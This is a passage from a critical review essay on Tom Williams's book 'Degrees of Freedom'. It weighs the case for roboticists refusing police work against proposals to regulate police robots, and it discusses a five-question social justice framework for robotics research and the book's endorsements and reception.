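As evidence on police behavior, Williams and Haring cite about 500 filmed incidents of violence that a lawyer collected in just over two weeks of the 2020 protests. They also cite complaint figures from Los Angeles, where civilians won 5% of their complaints against the police, 1% of those about force and none of those about discrimination. A weaker example is the death of Jose Guerena, a former Marine whom officers shot in his home during a drug raid in 2011. The heavily armed police team had a robot, and Williams and Haring count his death among the disasters to which police robots have led, but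 they describe nothing the robot did to cause it.

Williams and Haring then describe the origins of American policing. Southern forces grew out of slave patrols, the Texas Rangers protected white colonists by attacking Native and Mexican residents, and northeastern forces controlled immigrant workers. They say there is no evidence that the institution's dispositions have fundamentally changed. But an institution's origins can't show how it behaves today, so their argument depends heavily on their account of its incentives.

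That account comes from the legal scholar Michelle Alexander. The federal government rewarded police departments with grants for drug arrests, and departments could add to their budgets by seizing property. The law let officers stop almost anyone on suspicion of drugs and take race into account. Convictions then shut people out of jobs, public housing and, in many places, voting, which pushed some of them back toward crime. This is the best part of the evidence because it explains how unequal results can continue without any officer intending them.

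Williams and Haring conclude that roboticists should refuse all collaboration with the police. When they review other people's papers and grant applications, they should ask for four things:

- the origins of the police agency, and why the collaboration is acceptable in light of them
- any evidence of violence or racism in the department over the past ten years
- team members qualified to judge that evidence, especially scholars from affected communities and from fields such as sociology
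- proof that the communities where the robots will operate approve and have helped design them

Abolitionist robotics goes further than refusal. Williams and Haring want roboticists to campaign for new social systems to replace the police, and for city and state laws that restrict police robots in the meantime. Roboticists could continue useful work with other partners. For example, social workers might use a robot to interview children who have witnessed crimes. A replacement for the police bomb squad is harder to name, and Williams and Haring don't design one.

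### What "End Effector" adds

Williams says in the newsletter that "End Effector", the book's chapter on policing, covers how police use robots and the history that explains why these robots "inevitably" reinforce racialized surveillance and violence. This claim is stronger than the one in the 2023 paper, where Williams and Haring allowed that bomb disposal robots might pose no direct risk, but objected to them because they legitimize the police and bring in money.

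Two months after publication, Williams made the argument about surveillance in an opinion piece for The Colorado Sun (2026). Denver had signed contracts with the drone makers Flock and Skydio the previous fall, and its police had since flown Skydio drones hundreds of times. Williams warned that software from companies such as Palantir can combine drone footage with license plate records to track sightings over time. Predictive systems can then use that information to determine whom the police watch next, which produces new footage for later predictions.

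He also argued that robots could make police more violent. Distance can weaken an operator's sense of responsibility, an effect called moral buffering. An officer flying a drone can also only move it or use whatever it carries, whereas an officer on foot can talk, wait or help someone up. These are good reasons to expect more violence, but they aren't measurements of what happens when departments buy drones.

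### The case for police robots under legal rules

Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari (2023), in *Regulating Police Robots*, share many of Williams's worries. They expect robots to spread surveillance, and warn that biased algorithms and unequal deployment could make racial injustice worse. But they would look separately at each job a robot might do, such as answering emergency calls, using force, enforcing laws or patrolling, because they think it makes little sense to judge police robots in the abstract.

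Some of those jobs are easy to defend. A remotely controlled robot can approach a bomb, look for a missing person or enter a room where an armed suspect is hiding. In 2016 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used one to take a gun from a barricaded hostage-taker. Elizabeth Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016) notes that robots may protect suspects as well as officers by making arrests and searches safer. Officers who don't have to enter the room don't have to decide in half a second whether to shoot. Refusing to build such a robot also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of misuse.

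The hardest case is also from 2016, when Dallas police killed a man with explosives attached to a bomb disposal robot. The man, who was believed to have killed five Dallas police officers, was holed up in a parking garage. Carpenter (2023), in *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing*, calls police chief David Brown's decision unprecedented. Brown's defenders can say that the robot spared officers another approach to a gunman. For critics, the case shows how quickly a protective machine can become a weapon. The ethicist Patrick Lin accepts that robots can save police lives, but warns in Stanford CIS's *The Future of Police Robots Began Last Year* that people tend to use violence more when it becomes less risky for them.

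In response, supporters of regulation propose rules for how police use robots. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted by the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, favors using robots in situations that departments have specified in writing in advance. Isaacs and colleagues propose extending the laws that govern officers to cover robots, and adding new safeguards and remedies in court. They call the existing rules "anemic", so most of the regulation they support doesn't exist yet.

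### Can policing be reformed?

Williams and Haring say no, and cite reforms that disappointed. New York reduced marijuana possession to a minor violation, but police kept arresting minorities for it through stop-and-frisk. Drug courts made treatment depend on arrest, and most participants soon returned to the streets. Community policing gave the police more money and a role in more parts of life.

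These examples count against optimism about reform in general, but less against rules for robots, some of which would be much easier to check. It is difficult to prove that an officer stopped somebody because of race, but a city can easily tell whether its police own an armed robot. In 2022, San Francisco approved a policy allowing robots to use lethal force, then reversed it within days after a public backlash. Oakland's police also dropped a proposal for armed robots.

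In Denver, a less encouraging example, the mayor overrode the city council's vote against continuing to use Flock's license plate cameras. In Chula Vista, California, it is hard even to agree on what the drone program does. Isaacs and colleagues describe the drones as first responders that had answered more than 16,000 calls for service. Williams describes 20,000 flights, mostly over Latino and working-class neighborhoods, and quotes residents who felt that their homes now belonged to the police. Both descriptions can be true. If flights follow emergency calls, their distribution alone doesn't prove that police targeted those neighborhoods, but residents still have drones flying over their homes.

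Williams and Haring also call for laws restricting police robots, which makes sense only if some laws work. They disagree with supporters of regulation about whether good rules could ever make it acceptable to help the police.

### Does refusal change what police buy?

Williams and Haring argue that roboticists have unusual power because most robots are specialized. Anyone who builds a robot that fires a Taser or matches faces to a database of suspects does so deliberately. If roboticists refuse to build these robots, police should find them harder to get.

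There has been little sign of this since the 2020 letter. Around 60 American police departments were using Spot, Boston Dynamics's robot dog, when Calo spoke about it. Police in New York and Los Angeles went ahead with robot dogs despite widespread criticism, according to a summary of Johnson, in *The Nightmare and Dream of Autonomous Policing*. Police can also get robots without asking any researcher. By 2016 the Pentagon had given them about 700 through a program for surplus military equipment. Williams and Haring themselves make an exception for cheap, general-purpose drones, which many departments now want.

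The reversal in San Francisco came from public pressure on elected officials, not from a shortage of willing engineers. Researchers can add to such pressure, and refusing publicly may do this more effectively than refusing privately. Refusals may also have delayed or prevented more specialized machines, which is hard to rule out because projects that never began leave few traces. But on the available evidence, refusal by researchers hasn't stopped police from buying robots. That weakens the argument from misuse more than the argument from legitimacy, because a roboticist who can't prevent a purchase can still decline to endorse it.

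## What the book asks of roboticists and how readers have responded

Williams told AI for All Tomorrows that, besides designing better robots, roboticists should think about whom they hire, which settings they put robots into and why, and whether a robot is the right solution at all. These recommendations apply to the whole field and assume that roboticists have enough power to act on them.

### Who builds robots, and what for

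The case for hiring a wider range of people is partly practical, since designers tend to notice problems they have met themselves. In *From Actuators to Action*, a 2026 paper on robotics teaching, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a roboticist with normal vision, who may not think to make a robot accessible to people who see poorly. A roboticist with experience of disability is more likely to think of it. But new employees can notice a problem without having the authority to fix it. For example, the Filipina teachers who taught through the robot Engkey were represented by a white woman's face.

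In Building AI Boston's *Partnering with Robots with Dr. Tom Williams* (2025), Williams spoke warmly of robots in hospitals, classrooms and therapy. The robot Moxi, for example, runs hospital errands so that nurses have more time for patients. A student in his laboratory is designing robots that survivors of domestic abuse can use to practice telling someone what happened to them. Williams said that people will discuss some subjects more willingly with a robot because they feel it won't judge them or record what they say. They could easily be wrong about the recording, since an interactive robot needs a microphone and often has a camera. A survivor whose words leaked could be in danger, so the designers have to make sure that survivors can safely trust the robot.

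A benign setting doesn't guarantee a fair result either. Zhu, Wen and Williams (2024), in *Robots for Social Justice (R4SJ)*, point to smartboards (electronic whiteboards), which helped students learn but went disproportionately to well-resourced schools, widening the gap between rich and poor students. An expensive teaching robot could have the same effect.

Sometimes it is better not to use a robot. *From Actuators to Action* would have students ask whether a problem is one "that a robot should solve", and warns against robots that address "hallucinated needs". In special education, robots can help students learn, but schools often don't pay or support teachers to take the optional training, so the robot adds work for people who already have plenty. Such a school might do better to spend the money on its teachers, if it can, but a grant for robots may not be available for salaries.

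### Five questions for a robotics project

Zhu, Wen and Williams turned concerns like these into a framework. They adapted it from Engineering for Social Justice, an approach by Jon Leydens and Juan Lucena in which engineers work alongside a particular community on that community's priorities. Their five recommendations amount to five questions:

1. Which community should benefit from the research?
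2. Which human capabilities would the robot enhance for that community?
3. How does the community itself rank those capabilities, and who listened closely enough to find out?
4. What structural conditions, such as racism or poverty, shape the community's priorities?
5. Who has power within the community, and how does power run between the community, the engineers and everyone else involved?

The capabilities come from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who listed ten things people should be able to do or enjoy, including living a life of normal length, being healthy, thinking and learning, playing, and having some control over their political and material surroundings. Zhu and colleagues explain that a researcher should name both the capability and the community, because helping people form social ties would not be good if those people were organized white supremacists.

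The framework comes from this earlier paper, but Williams organizes the book around the matrix of domination. *From Actuators to Action* treats the two as complementary, with the engineering approach adding a way to work out what a community needs and how to help.

Zhu and colleagues examined all 521 papers from the main HRI conference between 2012 and 2022 to see how far the field already met these standards. Only 99 named a group of users, and 90 clearly considered that group's needs. Seventy-nine of those 90 aimed to enhance at least one capability, most often thinking and learning (35 papers) or bodily health (21). Only four were about play. The usual groups were educators, autistic children, people with certain disabilities, medical staff, and people in need of comfort or company. Communities of color and low-income communities were not among them.

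One author sorted all the papers alone, and the totals don't add up, since the paper gives the number left over as 417 when 521 minus 99 is 422. Neither problem is likely to overturn a finding that about four in five papers named no particular users. It is less clear that this is a fault, since a better method of recognizing speech could help many groups, and picking one for a paper's introduction may be a formality. Zhu and colleagues reply that even theorists should be able to name someone who would eventually benefit. But they don't expect theorists to consult communities about machines that nobody can use yet, which could waste people's time, and suggest that theorists cite others who have consulted them. They also admit that all their earlier work would fail at least one of their tests.

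Engkey can serve as an illustration, although Zhu and colleagues don't use it. A designer would probably name the South Korean pupils as the community and their learning as the capability. But the teachers in the Philippines are a community too. They gain paid work, which falls under control of one's material surroundings on Nussbaum's list, but they lose recognition for it, and the list also includes being treated with dignity. The designer can't decide whether the pay or the recognition matters more without asking the teachers, some of whom may resent the white face while others like the privacy. The structural conditions include the stereotype about who speaks correct English and, presumably, the lower wages that make it attractive to hire teachers abroad. Whoever commissioned the robot has the power to change its face, while a teacher who complained might lose her job.

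These answers suggest that the designers could make a fairly simple change by showing the teacher's own face and telling the pupils who she is. But an ordinary video call would do that, so the designers would then have to explain what the robot adds.

The questions can also change how researchers work. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (Korpan, 2024) applies them to the questionnaires that HRI researchers use to measure trust in robots. Researchers have usually developed these questionnaires with experts, undergraduates or paid online workers, and in one validation study 76.5% of the participants were non-Hispanic white. Korpan instead proposes asking members of the community that will use a robot what affects their trust. They would try the robot in person, rate the questionnaire items and explain their ratings in interviews, and the researchers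 would repeat this process until the questionnaire stopped changing.

That might never happen if members of the community disagree, and a separate questionnaire for each community would make studies harder to compare. Korpan proposed the method without testing it. Korpan had written *Voice in the Machine* with Williams and others, so the proposal isn't fully independent evidence that the framework has spread.

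### How much power do roboticists have?

Williams's recommendations assume that roboticists can change what happens. Some of his own observations suggest that other people make many of the important decisions.

In May 2025 he went to the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), probably the largest academic conference in the field, where companies show their products in a huge exhibition hall. He told AI for All Tomorrows that 90% of the hall was "humanoid robot, robot dog, humanoid robot, robot dog". The companies mostly presented the humanoids as factory workers and the dogs as tools for security or defense. He found it depressing to see the greatest minds from graduate school "primarily being funneled towards those domains".

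The 90% figure is an impression, and companies bring whatever will draw a crowd. But "funneled" implies that someone other than the graduates is choosing their direction. If most of the attractive jobs are in humanoids and robot dogs, an engineer who objects can turn one down, but the company can offer it to the next applicant.

Funders have a similar influence in universities. Zhu and colleagues suggest that HRI researchers pursue such a narrow range of goals partly because of how agencies fund the field. The US Air Force and the National Science Foundation supported Zhu and colleagues' paper. Air Force money evidently didn't stop them from warning against blindly trusting robots that police use for surveillance, so a funder needn't control what researchers conclude, but it still has a lot of control over which projects they can afford to start.

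Inside a company, the people who use a robot often aren't the ones who pay for it. Zhu and colleagues say that greater efficiency at work may mainly benefit executives and shareholders. They would start with a problem the workers had raised and judge the robot by what it did for those workers. An engineer can propose this but can't make the customer agree to it. Customers can also reward stereotyped designs.

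Roboticists have the most freedom over details that nobody else has specified, such as AILA's figure and hairstyle. Williams's criticism is fair in such cases, because a different choice was available and probably would have had few drawbacks. Even so, AILA's designers felt they needed to attract attention, so outside pressure played some part.

Academic roboticists also have power as a group because they review each other's papers. If reviewers at the main HRI conference expected answers to the five questions, every laboratory that wanted to publish there would have a reason to think about them. But authors might learn to write a reassuring paragraph instead. Zhu and colleagues foresee a version of this, in which researchers advertise a beneficial use for a technology and ignore a harmful one, and they want papers to discuss both.

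Leydens and Lucena's original approach recognizes that structural conditions limit engineers as well as communities. In the robotics version, the question about structural conditions covers only the community's priorities, and engineers appear instead in the question about power. It would help to ask directly who pays the engineers and what would happen to them if they refused. A tenured professor might lose a grant, while a new graduate on a work visa could lose much more.

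So Williams's premise holds best for the design choices that roboticists make themselves. Changing which robots companies build is much harder for individuals, as the limited effect of refusing police work suggests. That change probably takes collective action or help from people outside robotics, such as unions and legislators.

### Endorsements, but no independent reviews yet

Web searches on December 6, 2026 found no independent review of *Degrees of Freedom*, although they could have missed one in a specialist journal or a newspaper. Academic reviews are slow to appear, and the free edition had been out for less than eleven months. The book's entry on the Living Library, a website that lists work on technology and public institutions, repeats the publisher's description.

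In *Degrees of Freedom Update 8*, Williams called two endorsements the book's "first reviews", though Penguin Random House more accurately lists them under "Endorsements". Both endorsers have relevant expertise, but they also have ties to Williams, which he explains openly.

Ericka Johnson, a professor of gender and society at Linköping University in Sweden, praises the book's use of the humanities and social sciences to examine the power behind robot design. She also says it suggests how to build robots better suited to advancing social justice. Johnson co-wrote the 2023 paper on feminist HRI with Katie Winkle, and in a keynote that year she highlighted Williams's work on robots and race, which became the basis for one of the book's chapters.

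Nicki Washington, a computer scientist at Duke University, praises Williams for crossing the boundaries of mainstream computing. She says this helps explain how robotics reproduces oppression and why people can and should end these harms. She co-founded the Duke program that trained him to teach about race and computing, and he says the book "absolutely would not have existed" without her.

The third endorsement, by Bertram Malle of Brown University, is mostly about Williams. Malle calls him "a leader of a new generation of researchers" who understands the complex ways people respond to robots. He doesn't mention race, gender, the police or the matrix of domination. The publisher's page lists no personal connection between the two men, though Zhu and colleagues cite a paper that Malle co-wrote on robots' moral decisions. The endorsement suggests that Malle respects Williams's research, but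 it isn't evidence that he accepts the book's argument.

### Interviews, talks and teaching

Two of the podcast interviews took place before publication, with friendly hosts. The host of AI for All Tomorrows called Williams a personal supporter and had interviewed him on an earlier show. One of Building AI Boston's hosts performs improvised comedy and had helped teach Williams's robotics class, where students act out encounters with robots before designing them. After publication, White (2026) interviewed him in *525*, an episode of the engineering podcast Embedded. According to the show notes, they also discussed mines, baseball umpires and AI's use of water. These interviews let Williams explain his ideas, but they aren't assessments of the book.

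Williams has also promoted the book through talks and other events. He gave a preview talk at ICRA in 2025, in an ethics forum he organized with the roboticist Ayanna Howard. The Denver launch included a discussion with Bryan Semaan and an improvised science fiction story. In January 2026 Williams announced a talk at a brewery near Denver, an East Coast tour for March, and a monthly comedy night about robots and ethics. These plans show an effort to reach people outside universities, but not how many he reached or what they thought.

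Williams suggests that teachers assign the book alongside works such as *Data Feminism* and *Race After Technology*. He asks instructors who use it to email him. His published schedules are suggestions, so they aren't evidence that anyone has adopted the book.

*From Actuators to Action* is the clearest sign so far of the book's influence on teaching. Williams and the creators of three related approaches held workshops to decide what a robotics course concerned with social justice should include, and they settled on eleven principles and eight teaching strategies. One principle is to acknowledge and challenge power, for which they draw on the analysis in *Degrees of Freedom*. Another is to make classes joyful, so that students feel able to speak up. One strategy is to have students work with nurses, patients and families, as well as doctors, when designing a hospital robot.

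The team hasn't yet tried the full framework in a classroom. It also had little student input beyond that of the lead author, a doctoral candidate, and plans interviews and focus groups to get more. Since Williams is a co-author, the paper shows that he and his collaborators are developing the book's ideas, but not that other teachers have taken them up.

### Divided reactions

Williams told AI for All Tomorrows that graduate students at his talks on this subject are "more or less all on board", while older roboticists are often reluctant to accept the history. He thinks younger people are more socially aware. They have also had less time to build an identity as engineers, which makes it easier to reconsider what the job involves.

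He may be right, but a speaker isn't well placed to judge this, because students who dislike the topic can stay away and those who attend may not want to argue with a professor. Agreement also may not have much effect on the jobs they take. If graduate students do agree, and many of the best still go on to build humanoids and robot dogs, persuading them isn't enough to change what the industry makes.

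The reaction in Williams's robot ethics class is more mixed. In June 2025, before the book came out, he estimated that three quarters of the students love the course and one quarter don't. Some of the unhappy students object to content they see as "woke". Others dislike having to read and write at length for the first time in their engineering studies, which doesn't indicate whether they accept his views. He didn't say how many students are in each of these two groups.

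Even a few angry students could limit how widely teachers use the book. Williams said these students fill in teaching evaluations, and may complain to the university or report their teachers to websites that list professors for their politics. He thinks some teachers have good reason to worry about their safety. But he also believes the political climate makes the subject easier to teach in one respect, because students who have watched universities cut or hide their diversity programs need little convincing that it matters.
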